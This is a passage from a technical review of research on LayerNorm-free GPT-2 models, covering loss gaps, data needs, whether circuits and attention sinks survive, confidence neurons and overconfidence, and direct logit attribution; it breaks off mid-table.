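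All-TaperLN has no such ceiling either, yet its XL model has an average loss of 2.650 on the unfiltered Pile, which is 0.183 nats worse than the control but far below 130. Its fixed-target auxiliary loss may have helped by keeping the stream at one size during training. The result may also be luck, since slightly different weights could produce different losses on three rare documents. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to extreme activations and to changes in the type of text as an open question for their method.

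Filtering The Pile is reasonable for measuring typical performance, but it removes the inputs on which the failure occurs. Researchers who use the LN-free XL model on source code or on text extracted from PDFs should check the loss on each document first.

### More training doesn't close the gap

When Baroni and colleagues continued fine-tuning, the gap between the LN-free models and the vanilla control stayed about the same, because both kept improving at a similar rate. They had expected the LN-free models to recover with more time. They conclude that normalization provides a small, lasting benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace, but they give no figures for these longer runs.

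The 2024 results support the same conclusion. On OpenWebText, the 1,000-step run v2 ended with a loss 0.025 nats higher than its control's, and the 2,450-step run v3 ended with a loss 0.032 nats higher than that of a control trained for 2,000 steps.

But the lasting gap depends on the method, so it can't be a fixed effect of losing normalization. For GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, the gap is 0.034 with the 2024 procedure (v4), 0.056 with All-TaperLN and 0.067 with the sequential protocol of 2025, although all three remove every normalization layer. The 2024 run also used nearly four times as many tokens as the other two. If extra training doesn't help, something else about the older procedure must have left the model in a better state, perhaps its slower removals or the lack of an auxiliary loss. Running the 2025 protocol on Small with v4's schedule would separate these explanations.

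One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that LN-free models are overconfident, which raises their loss even when they rank the possible next tokens as well as models with LN do.

### How much data would a larger model need?

Baroni and colleagues claim that data needs grow more slowly than the number of parameters. This holds from Small to XL, whether one counts the tokens up to the released checkpoint or up to the last layer normalization removal. The table shows this growth from each size to the next.

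| | Parameters | Tokens to checkpoint | Tokens to last removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to Medium | × 2.9 | × 1.6 | × 1.8 |
| Medium to Large | × 2.2 | × 1.2 | × 2.8 |
| Large to XL | × 2.0 | × 1.3 | × 1.4 |
| Small to XL | × 12.6 | × 2.6 | × 6.8 |

From Medium to Large, however, the number of tokens up to the last removal grows faster than the number of parameters. The researchers doubled the gaps between removals for Large, so the token count reflects their schedule as much as any property of the models.

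Fitting a power law $T\propto N^a$ through the two endpoints, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $N$ the number of parameters, gives $a\approx0.38$ for the released checkpoints and $a\approx0.76$ if tokens are counted up to the last removal. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these exponents predict about 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens. If either estimate is roughly right, the supply of text is unlikely to be the obstacle, since developers now train models of that size on trillions of tokens.

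However, neither count measures the minimum a model needs. To find that, researchers would have to set a target, such as a loss within 0.03 nats of the control, and search for the shortest schedule that reaches it at each size. The released models ended with different gaps, 0.067 nats for Small and 0.014 for Large. Small might need far more data to match Large, which would make the growth look even slower. The totals also leave out the failed runs and the compute-intensive search for settings. Someone starting on an 8-billion-parameter model would have to repeat that search, and each attempt would take more compute.

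### Beyond GPT-2

The published claims have narrowed since the July 2025 preprint. In the September version, for a NeurIPS workshop, Baroni and colleagues already describe LayerNorm as not essential at inference, but they still refer to language modeling in general. They limit the claim to "these models" only in the ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The main result, a rise of 0.03 nats for GPT-2 XL, is the same in all three.

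Four models from one family, with the same design and training data, can't support a conclusion about transformers in general. All three abstracts still suggest that removal is feasible in larger models.

There is little evidence from other model families. The ICLR slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* include the question of whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". This implies that the team also tried it on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models, but neither an LN-free Pythia model nor its loss figures seem to be public. Neither the 2025 preprint nor the paper by Kanavalau and colleagues reports an attempt on Llama, Qwen or Gemma. The largest pretrained model with published results is therefore GPT-2 XL, from 2019.

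Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which a fixed scale can replace just as it replaces LayerNorm. The only RMSNorm models in these experiments are the TinyStories transformers, which have at most 30 million parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues caution that their experiments don't cover the very large activations that occur in modern language models. A constant scale would fit tokens with such activations badly, as it does the first token in GPT-2.

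Choosing the fine-tuning text is also difficult. OpenWebText closely resembles GPT-2's training data, but the LN-free XL model still fails on characters that OpenWebText lacks. Researchers could fine-tune Pythia on its original training data, The Pile. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma have not released their training data, and any substitute would probably lack some kinds of text that the original models can handle.

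## Does the altered model keep the same circuits?

There is little evidence on whether removing layer normalization changes GPT-2's circuits. The removal leaves most of the model's behaviour intact but changes at least one prominent internal feature, the unusually long vector of the first token. Whether the circuits change matters because researchers who study an LN-free model often want to learn about GPT-2 itself, and their findings carry over only if both models do the same thing in the same way.

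### What would count as the same circuit?

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gives a precise definition of a circuit. Treat the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another component. Keep a set of edges $E$ and set the contribution of every other edge to zero. Call the full model $M$ and the remainder $C_E$. For a prompt $x$ and a short list $T$ of possible answers, let $d_T(M,x)$ be the answer with the highest logit. The circuit is faithful to the model on a set of prompts $D$ if

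$$d_T(C_E,x)=d_T(M,x)\quad\text{for every }x\in D$$

Circuit evaluation compares a circuit with the model it came from. Two different models can match in their outputs, in which components produce those outputs, or in how they respond to interventions on those components.

Suppose heads A and B can both copy a name to the end of a sentence. In one model, deleting A makes the prediction wrong, while in the other, B copies the name instead and the prediction stays correct. Both models give the same answers before the deletion, and A may attend to the same word in both, but an explanation that relies on A alone is correct only for the first model.

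A reasonable standard for keeping the same circuits is that the same components matter to about the same degree when a researcher replaces their activations with ones from another ordinary prompt. Requiring every intervention to have an identical effect would be too strict. Deleting a head's output changes the normalization scale in the original GPT-2 but not in the LN-free model, so some effects must differ even if all the other weights are the same.

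The LN-free models' losses on ordinary text are close to their controls', but models with similar average losses can still disagree about individual tokens or use different components to make their predictions. Baroni and colleagues found the same three confidence neurons, which adjust how certain a prediction is, in the original, control and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Medium, but disabling them no longer affects the loss in the LN-free model.

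### Patching on a name-prediction task

The best evidence that the altered model has similar internals to the original comes from indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and it has since become a common test case.

Activation patching measures where the model holds the information it needs. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt with different names, then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The effect is

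$$\Delta=f\big(x_{\mathrm{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big)-f(x_{\mathrm{corr}})$$

where $a$ is the copied activation and $f$ is typically the difference between the logits of the two names. Repeating this for every layer and token position gives a profile of where the relevant information sits.

Baroni and colleagues applied activation patching to the residual stream before each block in the original, control and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Small. They used 480 prompts with varying names, places and objects, keeping the prompt length and the positions of the names fixed so that activations from different prompts lined up. They also ran attribution patching, a faster gradient-based estimate, and describe its results as "very similar" across layers in the three models. They plot the activation patching profiles next to these estimates but do not quantify how closely the three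 models' profiles agree.

Even a perfect match between the two models' patching profiles would be limited evidence that they use the same circuits, because any model that solves the task must produce some parts of the profile. Before the first block, the two runs differ only at the positions where the names differ, so patching anywhere else has no effect. By the end, information about the name must have reached the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Only the layers in between can show a difference between the models, such as one moving the name to the last position earlier.

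Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed at that position, regardless of which components computed it. If one head in block 8 moves the name in the original model and a different head in block 8 moves it in the LN-free model, the two patching profiles can be identical. The results therefore suggest that information follows a similar route through the layers and positions in both models, but they don't identify the heads that carry it.

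### The first token's vector stops growing

The clearest difference is in the length of the first token's vector. Baroni and colleagues measured it in the LN-free GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to that of other tokens' vectors. With normalization, it jumps to 3,600.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain this change, because the control still has the jump. The auxiliary loss doesn't explain it either, because the change also appeared without that loss. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model makes its vectors more uniform because its attention and MLP layers learned to work with inputs of a standard size.

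This large change in the activations might only slightly change what the rest of the model receives. With normalization, attention and MLP layers receive every vector at a length of $\sqrt H$ (before the gain), which is 32 in GPT-2 Medium. In the LN-free model, dividing a vector of ordinary length by the fixed scale also gives a length of about 32. These layers therefore receive a first-token vector of similar length in both models, and the effect of the change depends on whether that vector still points in a similar direction.

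### Attention sinks mostly survive

Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. One common explanation, which *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) summarizes, is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when the head has no useful information to move, so it attends to the first token as a way of doing nothing. Another explanation is that sinks limit how much deep transformers mix information between tokens.

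Baroni and colleagues count a head as a sink if the first token receives at least 30% of its attention. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, the share of sinks fell from 55.3% in the original (95% confidence interval 53.1% to 58.1%) to 45.3% in the LN-free model (42.0% to 48.5%). That is a relative drop of less than a fifth, while the peak length of the first token's vector fell by about 86%.

It isn't clear how much of this drop comes from removing normalization, because Baroni and colleagues give no sink rate for the control. Training settings alone can change how common sinks are. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports sink rates between 18.6% and 51.5% for 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch at five learning rates. Brief fine-tuning should have a smaller effect than a different learning rate throughout training, but measuring that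 effect would require the control's sink rate.

### Why sinks don't shrink in proportion to the norm

An attention head receives its input after normalization, so a longer vector in the residual stream doesn't automatically attract more attention. Suppose the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium has an ordinary part of length 500 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 3,565 that attracts attention. LayerNorm shrinks the vector's total length from 3,600 to 32, which leaves the attention-attracting part with a length of 31.7.

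Now suppose that in the LN-free model the attention-attracting part has a length of 400 and the other part 300, for a combined length of 500, and that the fixed scale also reduces this to 32. The attention-attracting part then has a length of 25.6. It is about a ninth as long as before in the residual stream, but only 19% shorter at the head.

The effect on the sink rate depends on the head. Suppose a head's preference for the first token comes entirely from that part, and 100 other tokens compete with equal scores. If the head originally gave the first token 60% of its attention, a 19% lower score reduces this to 36%, and the head still counts as a sink. A head that originally gave it 47% would drop to 27% and no longer count. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a moderate drop in the sink rate can accompany a huge drop in length.

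Sun and colleagues also found that the sink rate was not proportional to the largest activation in their own models. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink rate of 46.0%. When they replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squashes each entry of the vector separately, the largest activation fell to 153 while the sink rate rose to 61.0%. Training with normalization but without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink rate to 33.8%. They conclude that extreme activations can help create sinks in models with normalization but that sinks don't require them.

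This also means that a sink in the LN-free model may not work the way it did in GPT-2. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the original mechanism in GPT-2 Small. If $\tilde x_j$ is the vector that a head receives for token $j$, the score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ is proportional to

$$(W_Q\tilde x_i+b_Q)^\top(W_K\tilde x_j+b_K)$$

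One term of this product, $b_Q^\top W_K\tilde x_j$, depends only on the token that receives attention, so it changes that token's score by the same amount for every token that can attend to it. This term is unusually large for the first token. The first MLP layer turns the embedding for position 1 into a vector with a few extreme entries, and in most heads the query bias $b_Q$ and key weights $W_K$ together strongly amplify those entries.

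Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the model at a time. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of 40-token sequences to the first position, across most of the model's layers.

| Change to GPT-2 Small | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Replace position 1's embedding with position 2's | 1.7% |
| Swap the two positions' signals after the first MLP layer | 3.5% |
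| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three most extreme entries | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |

The sink therefore depends on the position, not on which word occupies it. Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that sinks still develop in models that lack query biases, MLP layers, or position embeddings, so sinks can evidently form in several ways during training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 to work without normalization might have weakened the original mechanism or partly replaced it. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran experiments only on the model with normalization.

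### Can an LN-free model stand in for GPT-2?

The LN-free model may be a useful proxy for GPT-2 because the procedure seems to change little. The model starts with GPT-2's weights, keeps all its heads and neurons, and trains on a few hundred million tokens of text similar to GPT-2's original training data. Such brief training probably didn't rebuild most of the circuits from scratch. Heimersheim also takes the model's relatively easy adaptation as evidence that freezing the normalization scale during analysis probably doesn't hide important behaviour.

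Heimersheim also cites work by Kissane and colleagues on sparse dictionaries, which are sets of learned directions that describe each activation as a combination of a few features. Dictionaries trained on a base model often work on its chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning can leave a model's features largely in place. But chat training keeps layer normalization. In the LN-free models, the first token's activations have changed so much that a dictionary trained on GPT-2 might fail on that token, even if it works well on the others.

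The altered model may not keep the same circuits, because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the model's predictions, not on how it computes them. Fine-tuning has to repair the damage from removing each normalization layer, but it could do so with a different mechanism if that works as well as the original.

In a similar experiment on a transformer with only about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced some attention heads with simple fixed programs and then trained the model to restore its behaviour. The outputs recovered almost perfectly, but the model had learned to bypass the programs, which could be deleted without changing its answers. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads individually important, the mechanism moved to a later head.

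In a larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small that uses sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Somani then removed all 25 normalization layers during 5,000 further training steps. This raised the loss by 0.009 nats, although the model with normalization did not receive the same extra training. Somani then studied how the model without normalization chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

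After two heads that seemed central to the task were deleted, the model still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly. After the entire selected circuit was deleted, it answered only 710 correctly, not far above chance. So the model already had a backup route that worked for 98% of the prompts before Somani tried to replace any heads, and later training only had to extend it to the remaining 24.

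This makes it less likely that fine-tuning has to create new circuits, but it suggests another way for the LN-free model to diverge from the original. If GPT-2 also has several routes to the same answer, fine-tuning could make the model rely more on one and less on another with almost no effect on the loss. Somani's audit started with the LN-free model, so it can't show whether that happened during normalization removal. The backup route may have existed before, or the 5,000 steps of removal may have created or strengthened it.

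Baroni and colleagues say that their models have similar internals to the originals but "should be used with caution as similarity is not exact". Heimersheim also leaves open whether findings would transfer to models with normalization, but treats this as secondary because fully understanding any capable language model would be a major success. A study of the LN-free model for its own sake doesn't depend on its similarity to the original.

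### A test that could settle the question

A good test would compare each component's causal effect across models. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so 156 components. For each one, a researcher could replace its output on the name-prediction task with its output on a prompt with different names, and record how much the preference for the correct name falls. Repeating this in each model would give 156 effects per model to compare.

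The correlation between two models' lists of effects shows whether the same components matter in both. It isn't affected by an overall difference in the size of the logits, which is useful because LN-free models tend to be overconfident. We should expect fine-tuning alone to change some effects, so the test needs the vanilla control. If the original's effects correlated at 0.95 with the control's and 0.94 with the LN-free model's, removing normalization would have changed little. If the correlation with the LN-free model were only 0.60, that model would be a poor proxy for the original on this task. Several fine-tuning runs of each kind would show how much the correlations vary by chance, and a control trained with the auxiliary loss would separate the effect of the loss from that of the fixed scales.

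Similar effects wouldn't prove that the components work together in the same way. The next step would be to test the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the original GPT-2 Small, first by running it alone in the control and LN-free models, then by deleting it from each. Running it alone would show whether it is still sufficient, and deleting it would reveal any backup routes of the kind Somani found.

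Using the same circuit in all three models is safer than extracting a new one from each, because extraction is unreliable. Somani found a circuit for choosing closing brackets that was correct on every prompt used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Two separately extracted circuits might therefore differ even if the models don't.

The attention sink is quicker to test. If replacing the first position's embedding with the second's almost eliminates the sink in LN-free GPT-2 Small, as it does in the original model, the sink still comes from the positional signal. Repeating the changes to the query biases and key weights would then show whether the rest of the mechanism survived. A researcher could also compare how accurately a sparse dictionary trained on the original model's activations reconstructs those of the control and the LN-free model, counting the first token separately.

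Researchers can use the LN-free models before this work is complete. If they find a circuit in one of them, they can test directly whether it also exists in the original GPT-2 by repeating the decisive interventions there.

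## Why do models without normalization become overconfident?

GPT-2 models without layer normalization tend to give their top token more probability than their accuracy justifies. One cause is that fixing the final scale disables confidence neurons, which adjust how certain GPT-2's predictions are. But disabling these neurons seems to explain only part of the increase in overconfidence in GPT-2 Medium, and removing normalization makes GPT-2 XL hardly any more overconfident.

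### Measuring overconfidence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities $p_i$ over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy of GPT-2's next-token prediction ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to 10.8 nats for a uniform guess. A better model should be more certain, so low entropy is a problem only when the model is more certain than its accuracy justifies.

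Expected calibration error (ECE) measures that mismatch. Researchers usually sort predictions into groups by the probability of the top token. For each group $b$, they compare the average probability, $\mathrm{conf}_b$, with the share of predictions that were correct, $\mathrm{acc}_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the group and $N$ is the total number. Because of the absolute value, a model that is too confident gets the same result as one that is too cautious by the same amount.

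The average loss minus the average entropy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if the next token followed its predicted probabilities, so a loss above the entropy indicates overconfidence. The table shows this for a model that chooses between two tokens and prefers the correct one 88.1% of the time.

| Logits | Probability of the preferred token | Calibration error | Entropy | Average loss |
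|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 0.150 | 0.582 | 0.432 |
| (2, 0) | 88.1% | 0 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| (3, 0) | 95.3% | 0.072 | 0.191 | 0.406 |
| (4, 0) | 98.2% | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.495 |

The loss is lowest where it equals the entropy, and it changes slowly near that point. Changing the logits from (2, 0) to (3, 0) almost halves the entropy but raises the loss by only 0.041 nats. A model can therefore be noticeably overconfident without losing much performance.

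### How overconfident are the models?

Baroni and colleagues found that the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's next-token predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 after they removed layer normalization. That is roughly the difference between an even choice among 17 tokens and one among 13. The calibration error rose to 0.034, meaning that the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average.

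The preprint gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The estimate lies far outside that interval, so it is almost certainly a misprint of 0.019. The error therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, not 18.

Baroni and colleagues give no entropy or calibration error for the Medium control, so some of this change could come from fine-tuning alone. They do report the control for XL. The next table shows their results on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile, with the difference between loss and entropy added.

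| GPT-2 XL | Original | Control | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

All three models are overconfident on this text. Fine-tuning with normalization in place widens the gap between loss and entropy by 0.036 nats, while removing normalization adds only another 0.005, which is within the margin of error. The LN-free model has higher entropy than the control, and its calibration error is only 0.003 higher.

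Baroni and colleagues describe all their LN-free models as significantly overconfident compared with their counterparts with normalization. For XL, this is true mainly relative to the original model, and comparison with the control shows that most of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

### How a confidence neuron works

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how some neurons in the last MLP layer change a model's confidence without changing its most likely token. These neurons have large output weights, but the vectors they write to the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits.

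This is possible because the unembedding matrix multiplies some directions of the stream by almost zero. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues broke the matrix down into separate directions, measured how strongly it amplifies each one, and found values near zero for about a dozen of them. The confidence neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

The final normalization lets this seemingly useless output control the model's confidence. A vector in an ignored direction still adds to the standard deviation, and LayerNorm divides the whole activation vector by that standard deviation. All the logits shrink by nearly the same factor, so the probabilities become more even while the ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

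For example, suppose the stream is (4, 0, −2, −2) and a confidence neuron adds (0, 0, 6, −6). There are two possible next tokens. The first token's logit is twice the first entry of the normalized vector, and the second token's logit is always 0. The neuron doesn't touch the first entry, but it doubles the standard deviation:

| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| First logit with LayerNorm | 3.27 | 1.63 |
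| Probability of the first token | 96% | 84% |
| First logit with a fixed scale of 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of the first token | 98% | 98% |

Under a fixed scale, the neuron still writes the same vector, but nothing divides by the increased standard deviation.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. They set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final LayerNorm working normally (the total effect, TE) and once with its divisor held at the original value (the direct effect, DE). The share of the effect that depends on LayerNorm is then

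$$1-\frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

In GPT-2 Small, the two effects differed substantially for the six confidence neurons but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. LayerNorm accounts for about 80% of the confidence neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Removing normalization might therefore disturb confidence less in those two families.

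### What these neurons do for the model

Confidence neurons seem to reduce GPT-2's loss when it makes confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues capped one of the strongest, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, at its average activation. The loss then fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but rose sharply on some where it was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

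The same behaviour appears on repeated text. GPT-2 has induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, which can make the model extremely certain once a passage starts to repeat. Stolfo and colleagues built inputs from 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they capped neuron 2378's activation during the copy at its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling one of the induction heads significantly lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron responds at least partly to the induction heads.

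If losing these neurons causes the overconfidence, the overconfidence should be worst in repeated passages. This would be easy to test by comparing the LN-free models' entropy on the original and repeated halves of such inputs, but Baroni and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Disabling the neurons in all three models

Baroni and colleagues looked for confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium by dividing the length of each neuron's output vector by the variance of its direct effect on the logits. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 had the highest scores in the original, control and LN-free models. On 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from the filtered Pile, they then replaced each neuron's activation with its average.

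In the original model, this raised the loss for all three neurons, most of all for 3144. The effect was much weaker in the control and disappeared in the LN-free model. Disabling all three neurons at once in the original model lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the LN-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

This is strong evidence that the neurons no longer do anything useful without normalization. They still have large output weights and write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, probably because changing these weights would have barely reduced the loss during the few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

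It's less clear why the neurons are already weaker in the control, which keeps its normalization. Baroni and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning settings are the cause, and found that the set of ignored directions was slightly smaller in the fine-tuned models. Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, could be involved. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found more ignored directions in the one trained with dropout. If OpenAI used more dropout for GPT-2 than Baroni and colleagues did, fine-tuning may have started to undo its effect, but Baroni and colleagues' published settings don't list a dropout rate.

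### Can the lost neurons explain all of it?

In Medium, the three neurons seem too weak to explain the whole effect. Disabling them lowers the original model's entropy by about 0.09 nats, while the LN-free model's entropy is 0.33 nats lower than the original's. If both measurements used similar text, the three neurons account for roughly a quarter of the difference. Other neurons may also contribute, because a fixed scale disables every component that adjusts confidence through the divisor.

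Replacing an activation with its average is a reasonable way to imitate removing normalization here. The fixed scale is also an average, so it already includes the typical contribution of the confidence neurons, but the model can no longer vary that contribution from token to token.

The results for Small look different. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the control, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as in the LN-free model, but its loss was still about 0.06 nats lower than that model's. They conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes than the disabling of these neurons.

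Another reading is that the neurons do explain the average confidence in Small, but that average confidence explains little of the gap in loss. The LN-free model's loss was only about 0.07 nats above the control's, and making the control equally confident closed at most about 0.01 nats of that gap. The rest could come from worse predictions, or from the model being too certain in some contexts and too cautious in others, which can raise the loss even when average entropy is normal.

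Disabling the top three neurons had the opposite effect in XL to the one it had in Medium. Baroni and colleagues write that it "caused confidence to increase rather than decrease", but confidence also increased in Medium, where entropy fell. They presumably mean that entropy rose in XL. If so, these neurons make XL more confident overall, and losing them should make it less confident. That fits the LN-free XL model having slightly higher entropy than its control.

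The auxiliary loss may also weaken confidence neurons before the final normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues penalize differences in standard deviation between tokens at the point where these neurons act. A neuron that increases the norm of the residual stream for some tokens but not others adds to that penalty. The control model was trained without the auxiliary loss, so the published comparisons can't separate the loss's effect from that of the fixed scale.

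GPT-2 also has ways to limit its confidence that don't depend on normalization. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly and shift the predicted distribution towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that L10H7, an attention head in the eleventh block of GPT-2 Small, raises entropy and reduces overconfidence, while most heads do the opposite. An LN-free model could learn to rely more on such components, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

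### Does cross-entropy push the logits too far?

Removing the final normalization lets cross-entropy training enlarge the logits, possibly too much, but the same loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the right token's logit is 2 below its only rival's, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02 nats, whereas if it is 2 above, doubling lowers the loss by only 0.11 nats. Doubling therefore lowers the average loss only if the preferred token is right more than 94.6% of the time.

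More generally, if all the logits are multiplied by a common factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to that factor, evaluated at 1, equals the loss minus the entropy. Training therefore shrinks the logits when a model's average loss is above its average entropy. So minimizing cross-entropy counteracts overconfidence on the training text.

An overshoot could still remain if training stopped too early. That seems unlikely for Medium, which trained for 312 steps after its last removal, because changing the gain is enough to correct the overall size of the logits.

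Cross-entropy better explains overconfidence on unfamiliar text, where training provides no such correction. If residual stream vectors are longer on this text than on OpenWebText, a fixed scale makes the logits larger too, even if the predictions are worse. The three documents on which LN-free XL fails are an extreme case. Researchers could check whether milder cases are common by comparing loss minus entropy on OpenWebText and on the filtered Pile. A gap only on the Pile would suggest that the overconfidence comes from unfamiliar text rather than from a general overshoot.

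### Inputs of variable size

Baroni and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Without normalization, attention and MLP layers throughout the model receive vectors that vary more in size. This may interfere with how those layers normally help keep the model's confidence at a sensible level.

Oversized vectors could plausibly cause overconfidence, because GPT-2's neurons and attention heads learned to work with inputs of a standard size. For example, an attention head that receives oversized vectors concentrates its attention more sharply and could then copy a token with too much certainty. But Baroni and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility and don't test it. Fine-tuning also makes vector sizes in the residual stream more uniform, which should reduce the problem on ordinary text.

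### Keeping only the final normalization

A model that keeps only its final normalization would help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows which possible causes of overconfidence are present in each kind of model.

| Normalization | Confidence neurons disabled | Longer stream enlarges the logits | Layers receive inputs of variable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers kept | no | no | no |
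| Only the final layer kept | no | no | yes |
| Only the final layer removed | yes | yes | no |
| All layers removed | yes | yes | yes |

If a model that kept only its final normalization were as overconfident as a model with none, variable inputs would be the main cause. If it were as well calibrated as the control, the cause would have to be the neurons or the growth of the logits.

Internal-TaperLN produces models of this kind from GPT-2, but Kanavalau and colleagues do not report their entropy or calibration error. They also trained these models with the fixed-target auxiliary loss, which discourages variation in the scale of the residual stream and so might weaken the confidence neurons even though the final normalization is still there. A clean test would leave that loss out. Kanavalau and colleagues trained a version without it on TinyStories, but not from GPT-2.

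The first two columns of the table always change together, so separating them requires a different experiment. One could take the finished control, fix only its final scale at the average value, and measure its entropy without further training. This would disable the confidence neurons without letting training on cross-entropy enlarge the logits. If entropy fell as far as it does in the LN-free model, losing the effect of these neurons and of other components that act through the divisor would be enough to explain the change.

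### Could recalibration fix it?

The simplest fix would be temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ chosen on held-out text. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing the ranking of the tokens. In an LN-free model, $T$ can be folded into the unembedding matrix, so the final readout stays linear.

The 2026 conference slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the reason for the overconfidence as an open question. No published work seems to have tried temperature scaling on LN-free models. The XL figures suggest that it would help the control about as much as the LN-free model, because their losses exceed their entropies by nearly the same amount. It probably wouldn't close the gap in loss between them.

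A fixed temperature also can't replace a mechanism that responds to context. Neuron 2378 lowers confidence mostly where GPT-2 Small is at risk of a confident mistake, whereas a higher temperature lowers it everywhere, including where high confidence is justified. Restoring context-dependent control would require either components that act directly on the logits or keeping the final normalization layer.

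## Which interpretability methods improve on these models?

Removing layer normalization makes direct logit attribution exact. It doesn't seem to make attribution patching more accurate, although researchers had blamed normalization for many of that method's errors. Methods that use sparse dictionaries or read circuits from the weights should benefit, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on the released GPT-2 models.

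### Direct effects and direct logit attribution

Suppose an attention head writes the vector $v$ to the residual stream, and $r$ is the final value of the stream at that token. The head's direct effect (DE) is the change in the logits caused by $v$ at the very end of the model, where only the final normalization $N$ and the unembedding $U$ remain:

$$\mathrm{DE}(v)=U\,N(r)-U\,N(r-v)$$

The effect is direct because the later layers have already run and can't react when a researcher subtracts $v$. A head that works mainly by passing information to other heads may have almost no direct effect. (Stolfo and colleagues use the same term for what remains when the divisor is held constant. Here the divisor changes too.)

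Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates this effect by keeping the divisor from the original run:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(v)=U\left(\frac{v-\mu_v}{\sigma_r}\odot\gamma\right)$$

Here $\mu_v$ is the mean of $v$, while $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the whole stream $r$.

For example, let the residual stream be $r=(3,1,-1,-3)$ and the head's output be $v=(2,0,0,-2)$, and let the logit be the first entry of the normalized vector. The standard deviation of $r$ is 2.24, so the logit is 3/2.24 = 1.34. Without the head, the stream is (1, 1, −1, −1), its standard deviation is 1, and the logit is 1. The direct effect is therefore 0.34, but DLA gives 2/2.24 = 0.89. DLA overstates the effect because it keeps the divisor at 2.24, while removing the head lowers the divisor to 1 and so enlarges the rest of the stream.

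With a fixed scale of 2, removing the head lowers the logit from 1.5 to 0.5. The direct effect is therefore 1, which matches the DLA value of 2/2 = 1. The next table adds the rest of the stream as a second component.

| | DE with LayerNorm | DLA with LayerNorm | DE and DLA with a fixed scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: (2, 0, 0, −2) | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
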